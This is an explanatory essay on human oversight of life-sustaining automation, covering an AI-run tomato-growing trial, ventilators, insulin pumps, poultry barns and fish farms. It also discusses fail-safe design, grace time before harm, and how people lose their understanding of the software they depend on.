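# Human oversight of software that keeps living things alive, and the risk of losing the ability to understand and override it

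## How software keeps living things alive, and the argument for concern

Life-support automation is any automatic system that maintains conditions a living thing would soon die without. Examples include an insulin pump that sets its own dose and the computer that runs the fans in a poultry house. People normally stay responsible for these systems. A nurse watches the ventilator, and a farmer carries a phone that rings when the barn gets too hot. But the software makes the minute-by-minute adjustments, often for years without trouble, and the person responsible may never have learned how it determines its settings or practised working without it. The problem of human oversight is whether that person could still save the patient or the flock if the software failed. The most relevant fields are control engineering, which is used to design these systems, and human factors, the study of how people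 work with machines.

### A tomato plant under automatic control

One very small example has nearly all the parts of a system that keeps something alive. In November 2025 Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, Idaho, started a tomato plant called Sol in a closed grow tent and put Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, in charge of the tent. A large language model is a program that generates text, which can include commands to other programs. The trial ran for 100 days, until 4 March 2026, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a web page that retells the project. DeVido's rule was that he would not water the plant, switch on the light or step in at all, so the plant would die if the model got it wrong.

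All of the model's information about the plant came from sensors, devices that turn a physical condition into a number. In *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, Buytaert lists temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, with two probes in the soil. The tent also had a camera, and the program tracked the difference between air and leaf temperature and the vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how strongly the air draws water from the leaves. Actuators are the devices a program uses to change the physical world. Sol had six: a grow light, a heat mat, a circulation fan, an exhaust fan, a water pump and a humidifier. The controller uses the sensor readings to choose which actuators to run. Here the controller was Claude, which DeVido's program called every 15 to 30 minutes.

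When the soil probes gave a low reading at one of these checks, the model ordered water, usually 200 ml, and the pump ran. The water raised the moisture reading at the next check, and the model used that reading in its next decision. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A sensor repeatedly measures a condition, a program compares it with a target, and a device acts to reduce the difference. Sol took about 1,200 ml of water a day early on and 2,200 ml on the last day, so a timer that nobody adjusted would have given the fruiting plant too little.

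A household thermostat also runs a closed loop, but its rule fits into one sentence. Claude had no such rule and made each decision afresh from the readings and its notes on earlier checks. In *CLAUDE + SOL*, DeVido, writing as @d33v33d0, explains that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and that the readings from a 100-day run would have exceeded that limit within days. So he gave the model a "sleep" tool. At the end of each check, the model used the tool to record what it had observed and done and to choose when to wake next. The program then deleted everything else. The model therefore decided how often it checked, and its only record of the previous week was its own summary.

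About a month in, the system crashed. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the listing for a talk that DeVido gave at a company event, dates the crash to day 30, while *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, which gives the fullest account, dates it to day 34. A recursion error (a routine that keeps calling itself, typically until the memory runs out) crashed the Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board used to read sensors and switch devices. Every device turned off, Claude went offline too, and the plant was in the dark for 14 hours. When Claude came back online, it turned on the light, heat mat and fan and ordered emergency water, and the drooping leaves recovered.

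It is less clear what brought the model back. Anthropic's listing mentions a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery" but does not describe it. A daemon is a program that runs unattended in the background. One common type, the watchdog, simply checks at short intervals that the rest of the system is running and restarts the computer if it is not. Buytaert's notes on configuring one set the interval at 20 seconds. If Sol's guardian worked like that, a few lines of simple code had to restart the elaborate controller before it could save the plant. But fourteen hours is far longer than a working watchdog needs, and DeVido may have added the daemon after the crash.

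Press reports describe the episode more favorably. Vedhathiri's *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* reports that Claude noticed the fault "as quickly as possible" and stabilized the plant within minutes, and HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* also credits it with a quick repair. These accounts are consistent with 14 hours of darkness only if the response time is measured from when the model came back. MDZ's *La inteligencia artificial que cultiva tomates* reports both that the system ran for 100 days without failing and that its hardware failed.

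Sol bore six to eight ripe tomatoes, but this is thin evidence because it comes from one uncontrolled trial reported by its developer. Tomatoes at a steady 20 °C go from seed to seed in about 100 days anyway, so nobody can tell whether Claude did better than a timer and a thermostat would have. DeVido also has a financial interest in the story. He told Semafor that he funds his tomato growing from a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that fans launched after the plant became popular and that had reached a market value of $1 million. His follow-up study, which he announced in a post that OKX carried, will compare ways of dosing carbon dioxide in four tents with one plant each. In one tent, the lighting will also change with the plant's growth. The study cannot show what the AI contributes, because an AI system runs every tent, including the control, which gets no extra carbon dioxide.

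### Watching, stepping in and falling back

During those 14 hours, anyone could follow the model's decisions live on a web page DeVido had built, and thousands of people did so over the course of the trial. These viewers were not exercising oversight, which means watching an automatic system with the duty and the means to step in, because they had neither. DeVido had the means but had promised not to use them. Because of that promise, an alarm (a signal that calls a person when a reading leaves its limits or a device stops) would have changed nothing.

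If DeVido had broken the rule, he could have unplugged the controller, but the plant would have stayed in the dark. He could also have brought a lamp and a watering can. Only the second would have been an override, which means replacing the system's action with a person's own while the living thing stays supported. The person in charge of most machines can switch them off as a last resort, but switching off life support can itself cause the accident.

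A designer can also build a backup into the machine as a fallback mode, a simpler way of working that the system switches to when it detects a fault. For Sol, this might have been a timer that kept the light on for part of the day and ran the pump each morning, without the model or the Arduino. The plant would have grown less well, but it would not have spent 14 hours in the dark.

People drop out of loops like this one with little formality. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a diary of a similar project, records the day it happened. Until then, the diarist had run Claude on a laptop, fetched the sensor data from a small computer and gone through it with the model. "The human was in the loop for every reading," the diarist wrote. Then the diarist installed Claude on the small computer, with a script that called it every 15 minutes to read the sensors, check the actuators, analyse trends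 and write a log entry. Logging in was the only step of the installation that needed a person.

### Where such loops run

A system that keeps a human being or 30,000 chickens alive has the same parts as the one that keeps the tomato alive, but the pace and the position of the person in charge are different.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. An automated insulin system, worn by the patient, supplies it. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts how much insulin it delivers. Too little insulin lets acids build up to dangerous levels in the blood over hours, and too much can starve the brain of sugar. The patient usually supervises the system but cannot do so while asleep.

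A ventilator moves air and oxygen into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. It measures pressure and flow many times during each breath and adjusts its valves or blower to match. In the ordinary modes, a clinician sets the targets, such as the size of each breath, and the machine meets them. Some newer modes also change the targets in response to the patient's readings, a decision clinicians used to make. The person supervising the ventilator is a trained professional but also has other patients to look after.

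On farms, a control loop may keep thousands of animals alive. Animals in a closed poultry or pig house give off heat, moisture, carbon dioxide and ammonia, so a controller reads thermometers and gas sensors and runs fans, air inlets and heaters to keep the air breathable. Fish in indoor farms are stocked so densely that they would soon use up the oxygen in the water, so a probe measures the oxygen and a blower or valve adds more. The farmer may be asleep nearby or looking after another site. Greenhouses tolerate faults better, and growers have gone further in managing them from a distance. 30MHz's *Autonomous growing is no longer a far-fetched dream* (2020) reports that a team from 30MHz and the consultancy Delphy grew cherry tomatoes remotely for six months in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition. The team's data came partly from sap flow sensors, which measure how fast water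 moves through the stem.

A spacecraft's crew cannot let in fresh air, so machinery has to remove the carbon dioxide they breathe out and replace the oxygen. A project in Arizona practices supervising such a cabin, using a habitat that imitates a Mars base. SAM at Biosphere 2's *Research Teams* describes a mission control that monitors the air at all times and guides the crew, with a 20-minute delay on every message to simulate the distance. When the humidity spiked and then began to swing up and down in a regular pattern, the controllers had to find out whether the reading was false before they could look for a cause. They could check because the carbon dioxide and pressure sensors also measured humidity. Asking the crew a question and getting an answer took 40 minutes. Anyone who oversees a loop from a distance is in this position to some degree, because they rely on sensor readings that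 can be wrong.

Nearly all of these systems need electricity, and many also need a data link. Sol needed both, since Claude runs in data centres and even a working tent in Boise was useless without a connection to them. The power grid itself contains many closed loops. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so automatic controllers raise or lower the output of power stations when the grid's frequency drifts. Telephone networks use software to route emergency calls to the right answering centre. Call routing does not keep anyone alive in the way a ventilator does, but people rely on it to get help when something else has failed. A patient who uses a ventilator at home therefore depends on this infrastructure both for the power that runs the machine and for the call that brings an ambulance.

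### The argument

The argument for concern about these systems consists of five claims and a conclusion. Evidence could refute each of the claims.

1. More lives depend on software. The claim is about dependence, and use alone is not enough: a barn with a computer counts only if the animals would die once the computer stopped and nobody stepped in. Figures that showed the number of such patients and animals to be flat or falling would refute it.

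2. The people who depend on the software, or who supervise it, often cannot inspect it or explain what it does. Tests in which ordinary patients, nurses and farmers correctly predicted what their systems would do, and correctly diagnosed them when they misbehaved, would count heavily against this. Such people would not have to read the program's code. A farmer who can tell why the fans sped up, and whether they should have, understands a good deal.

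3. Long reliable service weakens people's ability to notice a failure and take over. Attention drifts from a machine that is always right, and unused abilities fade, which researchers call skill decay. The claim would fall if people who had supervised a reliable system for months caught and handled its failures as well as people who had been doing the work by hand. It would lose most of its force if a little regular practice closed the gap.

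4. The software sometimes fails. Taken literally, this needs one documented failure, and Sol's Arduino provides it. The version worth arguing about says that failures happen often enough to matter, given what they cost and given how often people fail at the same task. Low failure rates over many years of service, including rare events that strike many devices at once, would refute that version.

5. When the software fails, harm arrives before help. Everything here turns on grace time, the time between the loss of life support and serious harm, and on whether someone can notice, reach the patient or animal and act within it. To refute the claim for a given system, one would show that alarms, fallback modes and spare equipment reliably win that race. Sol's recovery after 14 hours in the dark is one race won, by a plant that could afford to wait.

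The conclusion is that people become unable to prevent a harm they can see coming, because they no longer have the means, the knowledge or the time to act.

The conclusion follows only where all five claims are true of the same system and the same people. A woman who cannot explain her insulin pump's program may still carry an injection pen that she knows how to use. A grid engineer may understand a control loop thoroughly but have only seconds to correct it. Evidence that software is opaque in one industry and that rescue is slow in another does not show that people in either are helpless.

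The word "become" also implies that people have lost an ability they used to have. This is sometimes true. A farmer who once judged the air in the barn by walking through it may now judge it from a screen. But the parents of a very premature baby depend completely on the software in a ventilator, and it took no ability away from them, because they could never have done the ventilator's work themselves.

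## Why life support cannot simply be switched off

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that people can put a system into, and leave it in, without causing harm. A table saw is in a safe state when it is off, so anyone who sees it malfunctioning can unplug it and look for the fault later. A ventilator has no safe state while a patient depends on it. For some patients, a ventilator that stops is worse than no ventilator. *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*, which draws on interviews with people in New Zealand who have neuromuscular disorders, describes users who cannot take off their own masks. If the power fails while they sleep, the mask could suffocate them.

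Whether it is safe to switch life support off also depends on how long it stays off and which danger is more immediate. Pausing an insulin pump is the right response when blood sugar is falling too fast, and some pumps do it automatically. Leaving it off overnight, however, exposes the user to dangerously high blood sugar. Sol the tomato plant survived its 14 hours in the dark but would not have survived a month.

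### Systems that stop and systems that must carry on

The usual way to make a machine safe is to design it to stop when something breaks. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" if a wire broke or a relay failed. This works because a stationary train is safe.

The term "fail-safe" is narrower than everyday use suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a component as fail-safe only if its failure leads directly to a safe condition. A component does not qualify if safety depends on a backup starting up. A ventilator that switches to its battery in a power cut is therefore not fail-safe, because the patient's life depends on the battery working. The term also applies only to a stated kind of failure, since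 a device can be fail-safe against a power cut but dangerous when a valve sticks. Life support has to keep working after a fault. Engineers call such a system fail-operational, or fail-degraded if it continues with reduced performance.

One way to build such a system is to install more units than the job needs, which is known as redundancy. The Apollo spacecraft's guidance and control system used triple redundancy with voting, according to *fault tolerance avionics*. With voting, three units each calculate the same thing and the system acts on the majority result, so one faulty unit cannot steer the craft. Voting does not help if all three units run the same faulty program.

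Redundancy can also mean a reserve of whatever keeps the patient alive. *Technical results from a trial of the FREO2 Low-Pressure Oxygen Storage system* describes one in a children's ward in Mbarara, Uganda. The ward's oxygen came from a concentrator, a machine that extracts oxygen from room air and needs mains electricity. Over three months in 2018 the ward lost power 215 times. About half of these cuts lasted less than a minute and a half. In the longer ones oxygen flowed from a low-pressure store, and when the store ran down, a device switched the supply to a cylinder without anyone touching it. (The published counts of how often each reserve was enough do not add up, but the order in which they took over is clear.)

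It is harder to decide how large a reserve must be, because a backup that covers nearly every power cut can still run out during a long one. *Assessment of a storage system to deliver uninterrupted therapeutic oxygen* reports 1,284 power cuts during a 75-day test of a similar store. Of these, 98% were shorter than 100 minutes, but the few that lasted more than 400 minutes accounted for over 85% of the time without power. The store would have covered nearly every cut, but oxygen would still have been unavailable for 1,884 of the 4,295 minutes without power.

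Alarms need to be independent of the controller. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank's level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm that relied on it never sounded. A separate safety switch should then have shut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) uses the accident to argue for more careful design of both the alarm and the shutoff. In a barn, the same mistake would be letting the thermometer that controls the fans also trigger the only heat alarm.

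What the alarm measures also matters. Hatchery International's *Emergency response for RAS*, on fish farms that recirculate their water, recommends alarms on both water flow and dissolved oxygen. Flow can stop because of a failed pump, a power cut, a leak or a wrongly set valve, and low oxygen usually follows, so a flow alarm gives earlier warning in these cases. The oxygen alarm catches shortages that begin while the water is still moving.

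A designer can also add a second, simpler controller. The chip maker Microchip's *System Design Approach* pairs a powerful unit that does the main work with a weaker one that checks the results. The weaker unit can be slow and can average its readings over time, because it only has to react before a fault becomes dangerous. When it finds a fault, it forces the output into a safe state. Life support has no such state, so the second unit must be able to run the fans or the pump itself, if only crudely.

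Simplicity also helps on a farm, where there may be nobody to maintain the backup. Global Seafood Alliance's *The simpler the system, the more effective* lists the reasons fish farmers typically give for backups that are not running: they had not got around to it, they ran out of money, or the specialist left and nobody else could turn the equipment on. So counting a farm's backups overstates its protection.

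### Grace time and the condition for rescue

If every layer fails, what remains is the grace time. The condition for rescue by a person is simple to write down:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < grace time

Industry has close equivalents of both. The IAEA defines a "grace period" as the time for which a plant stays safe after an accident without anyone acting. Chemical engineers use "process safety time", which EEMUA's *process safety time* defines as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. (EEMUA is an association of companies that run industrial plants.) Akintoye and Harrow divide the operator's response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and require these steps together to take less than the process safety time.

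They also give a formula for estimating that time:

process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

The formula counts time from the alarm, whereas the formal definition counts it from the failure. For life support the difference can be large, because a slow drift towards the alarm limit uses up grace time before anyone is called. A controller can also hide the drift, for instance by speeding up the remaining fans as others wear out.

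Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to a distillation column in a chemical plant and simulated three faults: an overheating compressor, rising pressure and falling liquid. All three left far less time than the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. The two engineers concluded that an alarm and an operator could not count as a layer of protection against these faults. The oil company Chevron has found similar gaps. Its slides, *Process Safety Time* (2026), describe several cases in which the time available was shorter than the safeguard's response time, and note that such a shortfall may go unnoticed. Engineers at these plants calculate the available time as part of their job, but farmers and patients' families mostly do not.

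When a patient stops breathing, the time available depends first on the oxygen in the lungs. *Difficult tracheal intubation in critically ill* gives a figure of roughly 290 ml in normal breathing, and an anaesthetised patient uses about 250 ml a minute, so the supply lasts a little over a minute. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand greatly increases this store. Russotto and Sorbello (2025), in *Airway management in critically ill patients*, give a resting lung volume of 30 to 35 ml per kilogram in healthy people and an oxygen consumption of 230 ml a minute. At those rates, a 70 kg adult whose lungs held only oxygen would have enough for nine or ten minutes.

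When breathing stops, sick people run out of oxygen much sooner than healthy people. Collapsed or flooded lungs hold less oxygen, and fever and infection make the body use it faster. Doctors measure safe apnoea time, which is how long a person can go without breathing before the oxygen saturation of their blood falls from 100% to 90%. Below 90%, saturation drops steeply. *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation* cites estimates of just under 5 minutes for a moderately ill adult of normal size and 2.5 to 3 minutes for an obese one. In one group of children in *Apnoeic oxygenation during paediatric intubation*, saturation fell below 95% in a median of 127 seconds without extra oxygen. Gutierrez, Chittal and colleagues (2026) write in *Preoxygenation When Standard Approaches Fail* that critically ill patients "may tolerate only seconds of apnea".

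All of these figures come from intubation, the placing of a breathing tube, when doctors have usually given oxygen first and drugs have stopped the patient's own breathing. A patient on a ventilator who can still take weak breaths would last longer. A patient already on a high concentration of oxygen has a larger store of it than one on ordinary air. The figures are still the best guide to what happens when a ventilator stops, which does happen in hospitals. *Critical events in intensive care unit* classifies 16 of 54 recorded events as ventilator failures, and in another six the patient had become disconnected.

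Fish in a crowded tank have somewhat longer. *Solar power could save your fish farm*, a Farmer's Weekly article for South African tilapia farmers, says that fish start gasping at the surface about 10 minutes after a power cut and may die as little as 10 minutes later. This is a magazine's rule of thumb for warm water and more than 20 kg of fish per cubic metre. By these figures, a farmer who waits until the fish gasp may have already lost half the time available to act.

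### The barn in Nova Scotia

On the night of Friday 24 July 2026, someone broke into a two-storey poultry barn near Lunenburg, Nova Scotia, and switched off the ventilation fans on the first floor. The equipment recorded the shutdown at about 9.45 p.m., police told Global News. By morning the first floor had reached 37 °C and about 10,000 chickens were dead, according to The Canadian Press' *Intruder shut off barn's ventilation fans, killing 10,000 chickens* (2026). Workers noticed the smell as they approached the barn about 12 hours after the break-in. In August police had still not charged anyone because they lacked evidence, according to Global News' *Faulty extension cord blamed for N.S. fire that killed 10K chickens*. That headline is wrong about the cause of death, because the fire was a small one in a shed weeks later.

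A person turned the fans off at the switch, so this case is not evidence that life-support software fails. It does show unusually clearly how short grace time is in a closed barn, because the birds on the second floor, in the same building on the same summer night, were unaffected.

The reports give no temperatures between the evening and the morning, so the first floor may have become lethal after one hour or after eight. A rough calculation shows the fastest the air could warm. Suppose that 10,000 birds give off 10 watts of heat each, or 100 kW in all, into 5,000 cubic metres of air. These are illustrative round figures, not measurements from the Lunenburg barn. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so the barn holds 6,000 kg of it, and warming each kilogram by 1 °C takes about 1 kJ. Warming all the air by 1 °C therefore takes 6,000 kJ, which the birds give off in 60 seconds at 100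 kJ a second.

At 1 °C a minute, a barn that started at 22 °C would reach 37 °C in 15 minutes. If the alarm were set at 30 °C, the farmer would have (37 − 30) ÷ 1 = 7 minutes after it sounded, according to Akintoye and Harrow's formula. For the farmer to have even 20 minutes, the air would have to warm no faster than about 0.35 °C a minute.

A real barn warms more slowly than this estimate, which assumes that all the heat goes into the air and stays there. The walls, floor and litter absorb some of it, some escapes through the roof and gaps, and the birds give off part of their heat as water vapour, which makes the air damper without warming it. The birds' bodies also take time to heat up. A 2 kg bird that kept all of its 10 watts would warm by one degree in roughly 12 minutes, so even a flock that could lose no heat would take most of an hour to warm by four or five degrees. In other ways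 the estimate is too hopeful, because it ignores that damp air makes panting less effective and that carbon dioxide and ammonia build up. We can be confident only that the birds had less than 12 hours, though they quite possibly had only one or two.

Nobody noticed for about 12 hours that the fans had stopped. Diagnosing the problem would have taken a moment, since the fans were silent and the barn was hot, and the remedy was to turn a switch back on. The equipment had recorded the minute at which the fans stopped, but nobody read the record until morning. The police statements in the press do not mention whether the barn had an alarm.

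### Which failures leave time for a person

How much a person can contribute depends on how fast the failure develops. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic human factors paper on industrial plants, sorts failures by this speed. It recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. The difficult cases are those that a person or an automatic system has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight.

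If the process can run for several minutes without attention, the operator has time to work out what is happening and act. Faster failures leave no time to think, but an operator may be able to gain time with a response practised so often that it needs no thought. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the training covers every type. If the response takes more steps than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them. Failures that are over within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, the process should not be built.

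The table applies her division to six cases. Its figures for the insulin pump and the cryogenic tank (a vessel of liquid nitrogen that keeps embryos or cells frozen) are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements of a particular failure.

| What loses support | Grace time | Basis | Response that could be fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on a ventilator | Seconds in some critically ill adults, about 2.5 to 5 minutes in others | Gutierrez and colleagues; *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation* | Automatic backup, or practised ventilation by hand if someone is at the bedside |
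| Densely stocked fish tank | About 20 minutes | Farmer's Weekly, rule of thumb | Automatic oxygen supply, or a practised response by someone on site |
| Closed poultry barn | Under 12 hours in Nova Scotia; air could reach 37 °C in 15 minutes at the very fastest | The Canadian Press; estimate above | Practised response, if an alarm reaches someone nearby |
| Insulin pump user | Several hours | General physiology | Thinking it through, if awake |
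| Potted plant | More than 14 hours without light or heat | Sol's recovery | Thinking it through |
| Cryogenic tank | Days to weeks while the insulation holds, far less if it fails | Typical of the equipment | Thinking it through |

The division works well at the top of the table. A nurse at the bedside can squeeze air into a patient's lungs with a hand-operated bag, keeping the patient alive while someone else finds out what is wrong with the ventilator. This is the kind of practised response Bainbridge had in mind. If the patient has only seconds in reserve, the nurse will probably be too late unless already holding the bag.

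When a failure is slower, its speed is a poorer guide to what will help, because Bainbridge described an operator who is in a control room and hears the alarm. An insulin pump normally delivers only fast-acting insulin and leaves no long-lasting supply in the body, so a user whose pump stops has hours to act, but can sleep through most of them. If a tank of embryos loses its nitrogen over a long weekend, it may go unchecked until Tuesday. In such cases an alarm that reliably wakes or summons someone does more good than extra training.

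Her advice not to build some processes is harder to apply to life support. A chemical plant can be left unbuilt without harming anyone, but a patient who needs a ventilator is already in danger. If a hospital refused to use any machine whose work a person could not take over within seconds, that patient would die at once. For life support, her advice can only mean that the backup must be as reliable as possible.

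For farm animals, however, the advice applies almost as Bainbridge wrote it, because farmers choose how much grace time their animals have. Halving the number of fish in a tank gives each one about twice as much oxygen, so they survive roughly twice as long when the pump stops. Fewer birds in a barn give off less heat, and panels that drop open when the power fails would let some of it out. If a power cut would kill all of a farm's animals in 20 minutes, somebody decided to build the farm that way, usually because crowding lowers the cost per animal.

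A stop button lets the person in charge of a saw or a train end the danger, so pressing it is a reasonable response to any behaviour they do not understand. On life support, being able to stop the machine does not amount to oversight, because stopping it starts the grace time running. The intruder in Nova Scotia was able to stop the first-floor fans, and did. Stopping helps when the machine itself is doing the harm, as when a pump is delivering far too much insulin, but whoever presses the button still needs the means of an override at hand, such as an injection pen, a hand-operated bag or barn doors that open.

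## What it takes to understand the software, and how understanding is lost

When a ventilator stops, a nurse can keep the patient alive with a hand-operated bag without knowing the cause. But someone has to find the cause before the patient can safely go back on the ventilator. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it does what it does, so the same ventilator can be opaque to the nurse but not to the engineer who designed it.

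### Who can see into the software

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three causes of opacity in machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The first is secrecy, when a company or government protects itself by hiding how the program works. The second is lack of training because, as Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) notes, reading and writing code is a specialised skill. The third is complexity, which can make a program too hard to understand even for an expert who can read all of it.

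Each cause needs its own remedy. Publishing the code ends secrecy but does not help a farmer who cannot read it. A course might help the farmer, but no course will make millions of learned numbers readable. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that complexity depends partly on time. If a company retrains its system every few weeks, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Some systems can also rewrite their own programs while they run, so nobody can be sure afterwards which code was running.

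People in four roles may need to understand a device. The user depends on it, like the patient on a ventilator. The operator, perhaps a nurse or a farmer, runs and watches it. The maintainer repairs and updates it, and the maker designed it and wrote its program. Someone who wears an insulin pump is both its user and its operator. Lack of training mostly affects users and operators. Maintainers can often read code but may never see it, because the maker keeps it secret. The maker has both the code and the training, but struggles with complexity and with staff leaving.

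None of them needs a complete account of the device. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), a paper on how engineers justify claims of safety, uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding something as being able to use an account of it to reason, explain and act. The account may simplify a great deal as long as it is "true enough" for the purpose. A nurse may picture a ventilator as a pump that pushes until the pressure reaches a set value. This picture leaves out nearly all of the program, but it lets the nurse correctly predict that the machine will push harder when the mask leaks, and so check the mask before suspecting a fault in the pump.

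### The software understanding gap

In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* with the military research agency DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department's research office. The report claims that even makers often do not understand their software. It defines software understanding as the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they work, and are safe and secure, in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The gap arises when makers build software that goes far beyond what they can understand.

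One of its examples is a 2007 flight of twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan. As they crossed the International Date Line, the software encountered a condition its makers had not expected. An on-board computer crashed, and the navigation, fuel and communication systems failed.

The agencies blame decades of investing more in producing software than in understanding it, and they argue that market incentives are too weak to correct this. They also blame legal and policy obstacles that keep owners and operators from examining the software they depend on, which is secrecy in Burrell's terms. They want public spending on the scale of the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave $11 billion to research on computer hardware and $39 billion to factories and equipment.

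The agencies' claim about the cause is plausible, since customers pay for features but seldom for proof that they are safe. But the agencies do not measure the gap, so nobody can check their statement that it is widening at an accelerating rate. Some of their examples also fit poorly. The attackers who shut down a US fuel pipeline with ransomware in 2021 got in with a stolen password, and better analysis of the pipeline's code would not have stopped them. The agencies have a stake in the conclusion, because DARPA had started ten programmes on mathematically provable software in twelve years. The agencies also concede that large technology companies already find this kind of analysis profitable for some problems.

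NASA applied the report to its own work in 2026. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* puts less emphasis on foreign adversaries and more on the safety of crews and hardware, with particular concern about software that NASA buys or takes from public sources instead of writing. It also takes a firmer position on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program does what its specification requires. The four agencies list them among several suitable techniques, while NASA calls formal methods and advanced analysis "essential, not optional".

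A program that passed every possible check would count as understood under the agencies' definition, even if no person could explain it. Bloomfield objects that people still need to know whether the mathematical model behind a proof fits the real situation, and how to handle doubts about the tools that produced the proof. For example, an engineer might prove that a barn controller always brings the air to its target temperature, but the proof would not show whether that target was right for the birds' age.

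### Nobody has ever understood everything they rely on

Most people live with this gap without much worry, and there are respectable arguments for doing so. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He was defending algebraic notation, which lets people work out by routine what would otherwise take hard thought. Leonard Read made a related point about manufacturing in *I, Pencil* (1958). Loggers, graphite miners and lacquer makers each know their own part of the work, and nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, yet pencils are cheap and good.

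The philosopher John Hardwig extended the point to knowledge itself in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment or vouched for every step. If each had insisted on checking everything, they would have had no result. Hardwig concluded that trusting an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A patient who trusts the makers of her insulin pump is therefore being sensible, and demanding that she study its program would be unreasonable and unkind.

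These arguments show that not every user needs to understand every device, but they assume that the understanding exists somewhere. Hardwig's layperson is rational to trust the expert because the expert has good reasons, even if the layperson could not follow them. If the expert is only trusting a colleague who left ten years ago, nobody may have good reasons. In Read's essay, each worker understands one part of making the pencil. Whitehead, in his next sentence, compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. Saving thought for those moments works only if somebody can still think the problem through when they come.

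Understanding that is spread over many people is different from understanding that nobody has. With life support, though, the people who understand the system may still be too far away to help in time, because a patient cannot wait a week for an engineer as a pencil factory can. A practical test is whether, for each part of the system, the people in charge can reach someone who understands it within the grace time.

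If a ventilator stops in a hospital at three in the morning, nobody can reach the manufacturer's programmers within three minutes, but the nurse knows how to keep the patient breathing with a bag for perhaps an hour. In that time a technician can bring another machine, and the programmers can study the faulty one the following week. If the same model stops in the home of someone who lives alone and cannot lift a bag, the arrangement fails the test at its first step, even though the programmers understand the machine just as well. The fish farms whose specialist had left also fail it, because nobody there could start the backup.

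Wood and Rebera take a bolder position than Hardwig, arguing that people can responsibly use systems that nobody fully understands, provided the users have good judgment, suitable training and a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. They focus mainly on military uses. In one of their examples, an image-recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who looks at the video sees that there is no weapon, and so catches the mistake without knowing why the system made it.

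The example depends on the guard having time to look and a source of information other than the system's verdict, which life support may not offer. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that when the same recognition software runs a weapon out of radio range, nobody may be able to halt a mistaken attack. A farmer who can walk into a barn and feel the heat can use judgment to make up for not understanding how the software works. Judgment helps much less when an insulin user is asleep and her only evidence about her blood sugar comes from the sensor that misled the pump.

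### How a program loses the people who understood it

Understanding can also disappear while the software keeps running. In the classic account, *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

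A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that a stranger cannot do from the documents alone: say which part of the real world each part of the text deals with, explain why each part is written as it is, and add a new requirement without spoiling the design. Suppose a barn controller ignores its thermometer for 90 seconds after the fans start. A stranger can read the number 90 in the code, but only someone with the theory knows that the thermometer hangs in a draught and reads too low until the air has mixed, and that deleting the delay would make the fans switch on and off all night.

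In one of Naur's two cases, a group wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it and received the full program text, thorough documentation and personal advice. The second group was motivated and capable, but in several major instances it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities it should have used. The first group spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

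The other case is closer to life support. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production in real time. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated program text. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

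Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results. People discover that it is dead when they need a change and nobody can say intelligently how to make it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to recover the theory from the documents alone, and thought the team would usually do better to throw away the program text and start again.

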